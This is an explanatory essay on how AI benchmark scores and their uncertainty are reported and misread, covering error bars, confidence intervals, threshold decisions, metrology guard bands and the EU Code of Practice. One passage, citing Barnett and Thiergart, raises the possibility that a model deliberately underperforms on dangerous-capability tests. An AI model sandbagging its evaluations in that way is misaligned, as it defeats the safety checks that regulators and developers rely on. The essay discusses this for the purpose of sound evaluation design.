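For *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) invited researchers who had published journal articles in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to a website, where 473 of them adjusted a figure until two means with error bars looked just far enough apart to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The bars showed either 95% confidence intervals or one standard error. Most respondents did not understand how overlap relates to significance. Many did not adequately distinguish the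 two kinds of bar, or realise that it matters whether the two means come from separate groups or from the same people measured twice. The respondents were volunteers, so the error rate among all researchers could differ.

The right answer depends on the kind of bar. Suppose two models take separate tests of 200 tasks, and each score has the running example's standard error of 3.24 points. The standard error of the difference between their scores is 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6 points.

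| Difference between scores (points) | p-value | Bars of one standard error | 95% confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 0.16 | Just touch | Overlap |
| 9.0 | 0.05 | 2.5 points apart | Overlap by 3.7 points |
| 12.7 | 0.006 | 6.2 points apart | Just touch |

Readers who take any gap between standard-error bars as proof of a difference will be convinced too easily. When the bars are confidence intervals, readers who take any overlap as proof of no difference will miss some real differences. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo suggests that missing some differences is arguably acceptable for AI benchmarks, because their scores are noisy measures of what people want to know. That makes sense when a developer claims to have the best model, but not in a safety test, where the missed difference could be a decline.

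Doctors make a related mistake when a confidence interval includes zero. In *Crossing the null does not mean "no effect"*, Agarwal and colleagues surveyed internal medicine physicians about treatment effects with wide confidence intervals. When the interval included zero, fewer than 20% of the physicians identified a non-zero effect. The equivalent in an AI evaluation would be to conclude that a new model is as safe as the old one because it scored "3 ± 5 points worse", even though that interval runs from 2 points better to 8 points worse.

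Scientists also encounter different conventions for error bars. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman cite a review of *Nature Methods* articles from 2012 in which 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and only one showed a 95% confidence interval. In the papers examined for *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs*, 77.6% of bar graphs showed standard errors and 15.3% showed standard deviations. AI developers do not always specify which measure they use. Arawjo quotes a label in which Anthropic says how it computed its error bars ("by bootstrap sampling within problems") but not whether they are standard errors or confidence intervals.

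Even when a standard error is correctly labelled, its confidence level depends on the sample size. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* points out that the mean plus or minus one standard error is a 68% confidence interval in large samples but only a 58% interval with three observations, the number of runs many AI evaluators use.

### What researchers think "95% confidence" means

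Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, showed 120 researchers and 442 students, all in psychology, a 95% confidence interval and six statements about it. One statement was that the true mean had a 95% probability of being in the interval. The study counted all six as false, because the 95% describes the procedure and not any single interval. More experienced respondents did no better. On average, researchers endorsed 3.45 statements, master's students 3.24, and first-year students, who had not yet been taught statistical inference, 3.51.

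This result is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than it looks, because someone who tossed a coin for each statement would also endorse three on average. The similar totals could therefore come from confident misunderstanding or from guessing. In *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016) objected that respondents had to answer every item, that none of the items was correct, and that some are defensible under another accepted interpretation of confidence intervals. They repeated the survey with two correct statements added, and asked master's students which items they would rather have left blank. First-year students endorsed correct and incorrect statements equally often. The master's students favored the correct ones once their admitted guesses were removed, but they admitted to guessing often.

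The psychologists Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich objected that respondents might have understood the statements in an unusual but correct way, for example as claims about the share of all such intervals that contain the true mean. In *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) replied that nothing in the data suggested this, and that such a reading only restates the definition and gives no information about where the true mean is.

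For a score of 140 out of 200, it does little harm to read a 95% confidence interval as having a 95% chance of containing the true rate, because the Bayesian interval, which does have that meaning, has almost the same limits. The harm is greater when the interval doesn't account for a biased grader or an unrepresentative choice of tasks, because a reader who is 95% sure that the true rate is in the printed range is then overconfident, whether the interval is a confidence interval or a Bayesian one.

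### Precise averages mistaken for predictable results

An average can be known precisely even when individual results vary a lot. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, tested whether people distinguish uncertainty about an average from variation in individual results. They recruited 2,351 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to imagine a contest in sliding boulders across ice. The longer slide would win 250 "Ice Dollars". The opponent had a standard boulder that slid 100 metres on average, and participants could rent a special one that averaged 104 metres. Single slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

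Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the two averages. These extended less than a metre either side of each average, because each boulder had been slid 1,000 times, and they were far apart on the chart. Other participants saw 95% prediction intervals for single slides, which extended 30 metres either side and overlapped almost completely.

Participants who saw confidence intervals thought on average that they would win 86% of the time with the special boulder, while those who saw prediction intervals thought 67%. The difference is 1.29 times the standard deviation of individual answers, a very large effect for a change of error bars. The first group would pay 80 Ice Dollars for the boulder on average and the second 50, a difference of 0.57 standard deviations. The boulder raised the chance of winning 250 Ice Dollars from 50% to 57%, so it was worth 17.5 Ice Dollars to someone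 interested only in average winnings.

Explaining both kinds of interval in the caption reduced the difference in price but did not remove it (72 against 54). These figures exclude about a quarter of the participants, who failed an attention check, but including them gave similar results.

A second experiment, with 1,830 participants after exclusions, added two charts. One showed the confidence intervals on an axis long enough to fit the full range of single slides. The other was an animation in which each frame showed one random slide per boulder. Participants also placed 100 balls in bins to show where they expected 100 slides to end, and the researchers calculated a standard deviation from the placements.

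| Chart | Average price offered | Standard deviation participants expected |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence intervals | 88 | About 11 m |
| The same, with a longer axis | 70 | About 11 m |
| 95% prediction intervals | 52 | About 17.5 m |
| Animated single slides | 49 | About 17.5 m |
| *Correct answer* | *17.5* | *15.3 m* |

For other participants, the special boulder was much better and would win 76% of the time. With confidence intervals, the average estimate of its chance of winning was only 3 points higher than for the weaker boulder. With prediction intervals or the animation, it was 10 points higher. The confidence intervals had already made the small advantage look nearly certain, so the large one could not look much better.

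#### Whether experts do better

Hofman and colleagues tested only laypeople, but Zhang, Heck and colleagues found in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* that experts make the same mistake. In three randomized experiments, medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty saw the same findings with the uncertainty of the average, the variation in individual outcomes, or both. Seeing only the uncertainty of the average could lead them to overestimate treatment effects substantially. Seeing both made their judgements more accurate and, on average, didn't change their other impressions of the results.

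Eckles (2023), in *Confusions about inference, prediction, and probability of superiority*, accepts that experts confuse the two but criticizes one of the measures. The probability of superiority is the chance that a random treated person does better than a random untreated one, which can differ from the share of people who benefit. Eckles repeats an example with three people whose outcomes without and with treatment are 5 and 0, 1 and 2, and 3 and 4. Two of the three benefit, yet a random treated person beats a random untreated one only a third of the time. The measure suits the boulder game, where only beating an opponent matters.

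Hullman, one of the three researchers behind the boulder experiments, commented under the post that she had come to doubt the assumption that all uncertainty matters to every decision. Someone who will use a model for a million tasks mainly needs the average and its uncertainty, so a confidence interval is the right display for them, and the wide spread of individual results is a distraction.

With right-or-wrong tasks, the probability of superiority is easy to calculate. If ties count as half, the chance that model B beats model A on a random task is

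50% + (B's success rate − A's success rate) / 2.

A model at 75% therefore beats one at 70% only 52.5% of the time. On a test of 20,000 tasks, each model's confidence interval would extend about 0.6 points either side of its score, so the two intervals would be far apart, much like the intervals for the boulders. On most tasks both models would succeed or both would fail, but a reader who saw these intervals could easily conclude that the better model wins on nearly every task.

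Zhang and colleagues recommend plotting individual data points next to the averages, but for right-or-wrong scores this would produce only a row of ones and a row of zeros. Evaluators could instead show the success rate for each type of task. In the earlier example of a model that fails all 20 spreadsheet tasks, readers would immediately see a success rate of zero for spreadsheets, which they couldn't see from the average.

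### Ranges and limits without a probability

A range such as "between 64% and 76%" does not specify how likely the values inside it are. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies of how people interpret such ranges. Interpretations varied widely. Some people treated all values in the range as about equally likely, while others thought the middle values were more likely. People were more likely to assume a roughly bell-shaped distribution if they were better with numbers or also saw a best estimate. Simple graphics made interpretations more similar.

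For a 95% confidence interval, the two interpretations differ moderately. If the usual normal approximation holds, the middle half of the interval contains about 67% of the probability, while a reader who treats all values as equally likely would put 50% there. For a worst-case bound, both interpretations add something the evaluator did not claim. In the example of a grader with up to 12 wrong verdicts, the evaluator has no evidence that 70% is likelier than 65%, but printing "70%" in front of the bound encourages readers to imagine a bell curve.

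In *The boundary effect* (2018), the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen, with Løhre and Hohle, gave participants forecasts of floods and volcanic eruptions as ranges, then told them what happened. Participants considered a forecast correct if the outcome was anywhere inside the range and wrong if it was just outside, and paid little attention to how far it was from the most likely value. They did so even when they knew that the limits were arbitrary, for example because a narrow range covered 50% of possible outcomes and a wider one covered 90%.

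Readers who think like this treat a typical range as a worst-case bound. They would see a new result of 77% as proof that "64% to 76%" was wrong, even though one in 20 such intervals should miss. They also reward evaluators for wide ranges, because these are hard to contradict.

The effect was weaker when the forecast described the upper limit as a value that "can" occur, as participants then considered higher outcomes consistent with the forecast too. An evaluator who has established a hard limit should therefore write "cannot exceed 76%" and not "can reach 76%". Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > will*, found another problem with "can". People use it for the most extreme outcomes in a distribution, but readers believe those outcomes are probable. For example, "the model can work for 20 hours" may describe its single best run, but many readers will expect that performance regularly.

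### Stated uncertainty and trust

*How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) reports that people who leave uncertainty out of charts worry about confusing their readers, making the data seem questionable and losing credibility. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested the last worry directly in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which covers five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read a figure on a topic such as unemployment, migration or global warming. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others read a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

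People noticed the uncertainty whether it was given as a range or a verbal statement. Their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly with the verbal statement. This is probably because a range limits how wrong the figure might be, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to guess the size of the error.

The finding removes one excuse for publishing scores without uncertainty ranges, but it applies most clearly to sources with no obvious stake in the number. Readers may already have less trust in an AI company that reports its own model's results, and they might see a wide interval as either honest or evasive. The experiments also used ranges of ordinary size, so they do not show how people would respond to one as wide as METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours.

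### Comparing the formats

Each way of reporting the running example invites a different mistake.

| What the evaluator reports | Example | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 70% | Guessing the uncertainty, or assuming there is none |
| One standard error | 70% ± 3.2 | Taking the bar for a nearly certain range |
| 95% confidence interval | 64% to 76% | Reading overlap as "no difference"; expecting single results to be equally predictable |
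| Range for single runs | 65.5% to 74.5% | Overlooking a real difference between averages |
| Range without a probability | Between 64% and 76% | Assuming a shape for the distribution |
| Upper limit with "can" | Can reach 76% | Treating an extreme value as typical |
| Coefficient of variation | 4.6% | Reading it as percentage points |

The entries for single runs and the coefficient of variation are inferred from how these displays work. Hofman and colleagues noted that charts scaled to show individual outcomes make small differences in means hard to see, but they did not test what readers miss as a result. There appear to be no experiments on how people interpret the coefficient of variation.

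Error bars on bar charts also mislead viewers, who tend to think that values inside the coloured bar are likelier than values equally far above its top, and to treat the ends of an error bar as a sharp boundary between possible and impossible values. Correll and Gleicher (2014) found that people drew more accurate conclusions from plots that fade out gradually. Arawjo proposes a version for AI scores that is solid across the 95% interval, then fades to 20% opacity at the edge of the 99% interval and 2% at the edge of the 99.9% interval. In the running example, the edges of the three intervals would be about 6.4, 8.3 and 10.7 points from the score. The idea is promising, but Correll and Gleicher tested a different fading rule, and nobody seems to have tested Arawjo's.

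The best chart also depends on the task. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared eight designs on Mechanical Turk: intervals, animated samples, density curves and dot plots, each with and without a marked mean. Marking the mean led people to discount the uncertainty slightly. The designs that gave the least biased estimates of effect size did not lead to the best decisions, and many participants changed strategy partway through. A format that helps readers estimate a model's lead may therefore not help them decide whether to switch models.

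### From boulders and floods to AI scores

No published experiment seems to have tested how people read intervals on AI benchmark charts. The existing finding most likely to apply to them is that people confuse a precise average with predictable individual results, because both laypeople and several kinds of expert did so, with different examples. Readers should also make the same mistakes about overlap, since AI developers use the same error bars as other scientists and label them no better. The exact percentages are less likely to apply, because a benchmark specialist who compares scores every day may do better than a psychologist answering an online survey. However, Hoekstra and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that experience alone is enough.

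The closest evidence on officials comes from development economics. *How Do Policymakers Update* reports that people who brief senior policymakers on research findings pay too little attention to how precise a result is and respond more to good news than to bad. Small pilot studies often produce large but uncertain estimates of a programme's effect, so officials who ignore precision will tend to expect too much of the programme. An official who reads a model's score on a 20-task safety test could make the same mistake, and a briefing that quotes only the score would omit the information needed to avoid it.

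Some AI developers and researchers may never see the error bars. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards, which rank models by score. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before, and seven chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations. Participants distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. Eight people from one university's network cannot represent the field, but the interviews suggest that confidence intervals will often reach their users second-hand, if at all.

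Expectations can also affect how people judge a model they have used. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 participants each used a language model, and their ratings of its usefulness and intelligence depended on whether they had been told it was a new flagship or an older, weaker model. If a higher benchmark score creates similar expectations, a lead well within the margin of error could make a model seem better to its users, whose experience would then appear to confirm the ranking.

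## Deciding whether a score clears a threshold

Regulators, developers and customers often compare a score with a threshold to decide a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model is too dangerous to release or reliable enough to use. Which end of the interval matters depends on the question. Ruling out a dangerous capability requires an upper limit on the success rate that is below the threshold, while showing that a system is reliable requires a lower limit above it.

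### One score, two thresholds

Suppose the 200 tasks in the running example test a skill that criminals could misuse, and a regulator will allow the model's release only if its true success rate is below 75%. A customer who wants the same skill for legitimate work needs a true success rate of at least 65%.

Each of them needs a one-sided limit, which is an upper or lower limit stated alone with its own probability. In a normal distribution, 5% of the probability lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, and another 5% lies as far below it. For 140 solved tasks, the one-sided 95% limits are therefore

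70% + 1.645 × 3.24 = 75.3% and 70% − 1.645 × 3.24 = 64.7%.

The test score of 70% neither rules out a true rate above 75% nor establishes one of at least 65%. Comparing the score alone with each threshold would suggest both conclusions, but it ignores chance variation. A model with a true rate of exactly 75% would score below 75% in about 46% of such tests, and one with a true rate of 78% would do so in about 13%.

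A difference of one solved task would settle either question. With 139 solved tasks, the upper limit would be 74.9%, just below the 75% threshold. With 141, the lower limit would be 65.2%, just above the 65% threshold. A 70% score on 228 tasks would settle both questions, because 1.645 × 0.458/√n is then no more than 0.05. The Wilson method requires 203 tasks for the upper threshold and 247 for the lower one, since scores vary less at a true rate of 75% than at 65%. An evaluator who used the two-sided 95% interval would need 323 tasks.

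To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is dangerous, meaning above 75%, the evaluator would need to see at least 160 solved tasks. A result from 140 to 159 neither shows that the rate is dangerous nor rules it out, so the regulator needs a rule for handling results in that range.

### Why safety tests need an upper limit

Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) points out that evaluations often aim to estimate an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Evaluators then have to find the model's best performance rather than its average, and new methods keep raising that maximum. On the knowledge test MMLU, Google's Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 with a new way of sampling answers, but GPT-4 was ahead when both models used an older one. Within days, Microsoft narrowly beat Gemini Ultra's score with another prompting technique. The post calls for AI evaluations to be similarly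 rigorous to the tests aeroplane makers run on materials, which cover fatigue, flexibility and behaviour at different temperatures.

A commenter in the post's forum discussion objected that the question in aviation is the opposite one. Airlines want to know that a plane can safely fly some number of miles, which is a lower limit on its range, and nobody needs to know the distance it could never exceed.

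Whether a limit is a lower or an upper one makes no mathematical difference, because a success rate of at least 65% is the same as a failure rate of at most 35%. Tests of reliability and tests of dangerous capabilities differ in who chooses the conditions of use. Engineers decide in which weather and at what weight a plane may fly, and they test it under those conditions. With a dangerous capability, the person misusing the model chooses the prompt, the tools and the budget, so an upper limit from one set of test conditions may not hold under another. If an evaluator chooses poor test conditions, a reliable system looks worse than it is, which leads to unnecessary caution, but a dangerous model looks safe.

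Another commenter suggested that AI developers should copy aviation by controlling where a system operates and testing it there, but conceded that language models are used in far more varied conditions than planes. The commenter also thought that if a model is dangerous, a frightening demonstration would be enough to prompt a response. The reply was that people will treat the absence of such a demonstration as evidence of safety, especially when release depends on it. That reply is convincing, because a release rule has to cover the case where the evaluator finds nothing.

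The two statistical guarantees that Apollo Research gives as examples also put the burden of proof on different sides. The first is that a bad outcome is "less likely than 1 in 10000 under normal use conditions", which by the rule of three takes about 30,000 trials without a failure to show. The second is that a model is above the allowed threshold with a p-value below 1 in 100,000, which would prove that the model is dangerous rather than safe. In the running example, the second would require a score of about 88%, so a regulator who waited for such proof would usually let through a model with a true rate of 80%.

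#### From a test score to a dangerous capability

Even a firm upper limit on a test score does not directly limit what a model can do in the world. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list assumptions that have to hold first:

- The evaluators have considered every way in which the model could cause serious harm.
- Any model that can do the dangerous task can also do the test task, which serves as its proxy.
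- The evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

Under the second assumption, a proxy test can rule out a capability but can't confirm it. If every model capable of an attack can also pass the test, then a model that fails can't carry out the attack. A model that passes might still be unable to, because the attack may require other skills too.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because evaluators can compare their own efforts with those of a realistic attacker. They see no way to do so currently for harm that a model causes on its own, since the model might deliberately underperform on the test or find a route that no human considered. They propose that developers publish their assumptions for outside experts to review, and that regulation should halt development if the justifications are inadequate.

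Publishing the assumptions is a modest request, and it would help readers whatever they think of the proposed halt. The halt is much more demanding. Barnett and Thiergart say that developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions, so a strict regulator would have to stop a good deal of AI development before any test had shown danger.

### Metrology's decision rules

Measuring laboratories face a similar decision when they check whether a product meets a legal or contractual limit. JCGM 106, a 2012 guide, distinguishes two limits. The tolerance limit, here 75%, applies to the true value. The acceptance limit applies to the measured value and may be stricter. A decision rule, set in advance, determines how the uncertainty affects the verdict.

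If the true value has a roughly normal distribution around the estimate y, with standard uncertainty u, and the upper tolerance limit is T, then

probability that the item conforms = Φ((T − y)/u),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. In the running example, (75 − 70)/3.24 = 1.54, and the probability is 94%. This is a degree of belief about one model, and the formula assumes that the evaluator knew little about the model before the test and has corrected for every recognised systematic effect of any importance.

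The simplest decision rule, simple acceptance, accepts any item whose measured value is within the tolerance limit. It is also called "shared risk" because the producer and the user share the consequences of wrong decisions. When the measured value is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50%, so the parties usually also agree on a maximum uncertainty. Under one rule from legal metrology, an instrument passes only if its measured error is within the limit and the expanded uncertainty is no more than a third of that limit.

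A guard band makes the acceptance limit stricter than the tolerance limit. JCGM writes its width as

w = rU,

where U is the expanded uncertainty with a coverage factor of 2, and r is a multiplier that the rule-maker chooses. The common choice of r = 1 limits the probability that an accepted item does not conform to 2.3%. In the running example, that guard band is about 6.5 points wide, so the model would have to score below about 68.5%. Requiring a one-sided 95% upper limit below 75% amounts to a narrower guard band, with r at about 0.82.

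The guard band can also go on the other side, so that the authority acts only on clear evidence of a violation. JCGM gives the example of a police radar with a relative standard uncertainty of 2%. If the speed limit is 100 km/h and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should ticket only drivers measured at 107 km/h or more.

The table shows these rules applied to a 200-task test with a tolerance limit of 75%, using a standard error calculated from each score. Accepting a model with a true rate of 78% is a false acceptance, and rejecting one with a true rate of 70% is a false rejection.

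| Rule | Accepts a model that solves | False acceptance at 78% | False rejection at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 149 or fewer | 13% | 7% |
| 95% upper limit must be below 75% | 139 or fewer | 0.3% | 53% |
| Guard band of two standard errors | 136 or fewer | Under 0.1% | 71% |
| Reject only if 95% lower limit is above 75% | 159 or fewer | 72% | 0.1% |

With a fixed number of tasks, any change to the acceptance limit that reduces one error increases the other. More tasks can reduce both.

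The share of wrong decisions also depends on the mix of good and bad items being tested. In another JCGM example, 90% of a factory's resistors meet the specification, and the factory uses a guard band of a quarter of the expanded uncertainty. Out of 100 resistors, it accepts 83 good ones and one bad one, and rejects nine bad ones and seven good ones. The test cuts the share of shipped resistors that are bad from 10% to about 1%, but 44% of the rejected resistors are good.

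The factory can calculate this because it has measured a large sample of its own output. AI evaluators have no comparable record, since there are few frontier models and each differs from the last. An evaluator can state how often a rule would pass a model with a true rate of 78%, but estimating how many such models exist is largely a matter of judgement.

#### A second stage for close results

When the first result is inconclusive, the evaluator can run more tasks. *Statistical methods*, iTeh Standards' catalogue summary of an ISO standard on conformity decisions, describes the standard's two-stage procedure, in which the second stage reduces the risk of a wrong decision.

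The evaluator has to plan for the second stage from the start, because it gives the model another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a model has a true rate of exactly 75%, and the evaluator clears it if the 95% upper limit is below 75% after 200 tasks or, failing that, after 400. The second chance raises the risk of wrongly clearing the model from about 5% to about 8%. Setting the upper limit 1.875 standard errors above the measured rate at both stages, instead of 1.645, brings the risk back to 5%.

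### Adding the same margin twice

If the evaluator and the decision-maker both add a margin for the same uncertainty, they make the rule much stricter than either intended. Suppose the evaluator, to be careful, reports the upper limit of 75.3% as the model's score. For the same reason, the regulator requires the reported score to be at least 1.645 standard errors below 75%. The total guard band is then 3.29 standard errors, although the only uncertainty comes from the sampling of tasks.

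| | One margin | Two margins |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks the model may solve out of 200 | 139 | 127 |
| Chance of accepting a model at exactly 75% | About 1 in 20 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Chance of rejecting a model at 70% | 53% | 97% |
| Tasks needed to clear a model that scores 70% | 228 | 910 |

With two margins, even a model with a true rate of 65%, ten points below the limit, would fail about two times in three. A regulator might want a rule that strict, but should then choose it openly. JCGM's more general argument against padded uncertainties applies here, because a regulator who sees only the 75.3% figure cannot tell that it already includes a margin.

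The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose the evaluator reports a plain 70% and expects the regulator to add a margin, while the regulator assumes the evaluator has already added one. They end up using simple acceptance, which neither of them chose. Neither mistake occurs if the evaluator reports the score and its standard error and the decision rule contains the only guard band.

Two margins are legitimate when they cover different uncertainties. The evaluator's margin might allow for the sampling of tasks, and the regulator's for better agent software that appears after the test. Each party should state what its margin covers.

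### Choosing with and without probabilities

A guard band already implies a view of how bad each mistake would be. Let A be the loss from accepting a dangerous model, B the loss from rejecting a safe one, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. Accepting has the lower expected loss if

p × A < (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p < B / (A + B).

Requiring 95% confidence that a model is safe (p below 1/20) is therefore the right rule for someone who considers false acceptance 19 times as bad as false rejection. JCGM's common choice of a 2.3% maximum implies a ratio of about 43.

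Real decisions often include a middle option, such as releasing the model only to vetted users. The table gives invented losses for three options, in arbitrary units. Withholding the model has a loss of 20 in either case, because the public goes without a useful tool if the model is safe, and thieves might steal the model if it is dangerous. The expected losses use the 6% probability of danger from the running example. Regret is the loss from an option minus the loss from the best option in the same case.

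| Option | Loss if below 75% | Loss if 75% or above | Expected loss | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 0 | 100 | **6.1** | 100 | 80 |
| Release to vetted users | 10 | 30 | 11.2 | 30 | **10** |
| Withhold | 20 | 20 | 20 | **20** | 20 |

Someone who minimises expected loss releases the model to everyone, someone who minimises the worst loss withholds it, and someone who minimises the worst regret releases it to vetted users.

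The best argument for minimising expected loss is that the decision then responds to evidence. A finite random sample never makes a dangerous rate impossible, so someone who strictly minimises the worst loss would withhold the model after 140 solved tasks out of 200, and also after none out of 10,000, which would make testing pointless. Expected loss can also be as cautious as the situation requires. If the loss from releasing a dangerous model were more than about 183 units instead of 100, this rule too would choose vetted users. Others could then see the caution in the stated losses and dispute it.

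The best argument for the worst-case rules is that there may be no trustworthy probability to use. The 6% accounts only for uncertainty from sampling tasks. If weak prompts had lowered the score by two points, the probability of danger would be about 18%. The expected-loss rule switches to vetted users at 12.5%, so an unmeasured two-point error would change the decision. Experts who disagree about such errors will disagree about the decision, and for an irreversible disaster there may be no long run in which good and bad luck even out.

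Worst-case rules need only a list of what is possible, which a worst-case bound supplies. If the 200 tasks were the whole target and at most eight of the grader's verdicts were wrong, the true rate would be between 66% and 74%. A dangerous rate would be impossible, and all three rules would choose release to everyone. With up to 12 wrong verdicts, the range would be 64% to 76%. A dangerous rate would then be possible and the rules would disagree again, but the bound alone would not show how probable that rate is.

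Minimising the worst regret is usually less extreme than minimising the worst loss, but the choice it recommends depends on which options are available. Suppose the developer could also delete the model, at a loss of 60 if it is safe and nothing if it is dangerous. The worst regret from releasing to vetted users rises from 10 to 30, because deletion is now the best response to a dangerous model. Withholding still has a worst regret of 20, so it becomes the preferred choice even though deletion itself is not chosen. This is a serious weakness in a rule for regulators, since a developer could change the outcome by adding an option.

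#### When the bounds already settle the decision

A decision-maker can first check whether the choice between the rules matters. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Which LLM for Which Work?*, call a decision settled if it remains the best for every value consistent with the evidence. They study a company that assigns a language model to each kind of work under a fixed budget, using quality scores that may be biased by a limited amount.

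Two calculations are provably enough to tell whether errors in the scores could change the best assignment, so the company doesn't need to check every possible combination of scores, which would be impossible. It first finds the best assignment using its estimated scores. It then lowers the score of every chosen model to the bottom of its range, raises all the others to the top of theirs, and solves the problem again. If the original assignment is still the best, no error within these ranges can change it. If another assignment is better, the company knows which models and tasks to measure more closely.

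Some errors never affect such a choice. If a grader scores every model too high by the same amount on one kind of work, the ranking for that work stays the same, but a grader that favours one model can change the ranking.

With grader errors as large as those measured in real data, the test settled only 1 of 210 cases. Choosing among several similar models is harder than comparing one score with one threshold, so bounds may settle release decisions more often than this test did. Still, the result suggests that decision-makers will often need better measurements or a view about probabilities.

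### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places special duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

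In that chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how a company should decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. For risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, the company defines measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It has to apply its criteria with a safety margin that takes three kinds of uncertainty into account:

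- changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements in capability after the assessment;
- limits of the assessment itself, such as tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, or the poor accuracy of similar assessments in the past;
- safeguards that might fail, for example because users get around them.

If the risks are not acceptable, the company has to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Before release, it also has to send a report to the AI Office, which assesses compliance. The report has to justify the company's decision and give details of the margin.

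The margin works like a guard band, but the Code requires only that it be "appropriate" and sets neither its size nor a confidence level. A company may also estimate its risks in words, such as "moderate", and a margin on such a scale cannot be expressed in standard errors. This flexibility is understandable, because most of the listed uncertainties have no agreed statistical model, but it means that two companies with the same test result could reach opposite decisions and both claim to follow the Code.

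CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable but have to fix their criteria in advance, so they cannot adjust them to suit themselves just before a release. Fixing the threshold but not the margin would give only part of that protection. In the running example, a company with a threshold of 75% could clear the model with a margin of four points but not with a margin of six.

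The Code is more specific about test conditions. Evaluators have to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model and the tools it will have in its expected use. This partly answers the aviation objection, because an upper limit for a described attacker is easier to support than one for every possible attacker.

#### Company thresholds

The companies set out their thresholds in their own policies. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* compared the Code with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0).

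Barnett and Thiergart describe the procedure common to earlier versions of all three. The company identifies ways in which a model could cause harm, designs proxy tasks and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the company takes a step such as delaying the release or pausing training until it has dealt with the risk. To catch dangers early, companies also test for simpler abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones.

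Testing for early signs builds the margin into the choice of task instead of the score. It works only if the simpler abilities come first and the gap is long enough for the company to notice them and stop. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently show that either condition holds. A statistical guard band cannot replace this margin, because it accounts for errors in measuring the present model, not for the abilities of the next one.

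#### Comparing a new model with an older one

The Code reduces some duties for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already passed the full process. One condition is that the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the older model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The company also has to allow for measurement errors with a "sufficiently wide safety margin".

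Equal scores are weak evidence that a new model is no better than the old one. Suppose each model solves 140 of the same 200 tasks, including ten that the other fails. The standard error of the difference is √(0.10/200) = 2.2 points, so the new model could be up to 3.7 points better at the one-sided 95% limit. Lowering that limit to one point would take about 2,700 tasks if the models disagreed at the same rate.

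Requiring every score to be no higher also becomes stricter as the company adds benchmarks. If two models are equally capable and their results on five benchmarks vary independently, there is only about a 3% chance, ignoring ties, that the new one will score no higher on any of them. A company could avoid this by stating beforehand how large an increase would matter on each benchmark, then checking whether the upper limit of the difference is below that amount.
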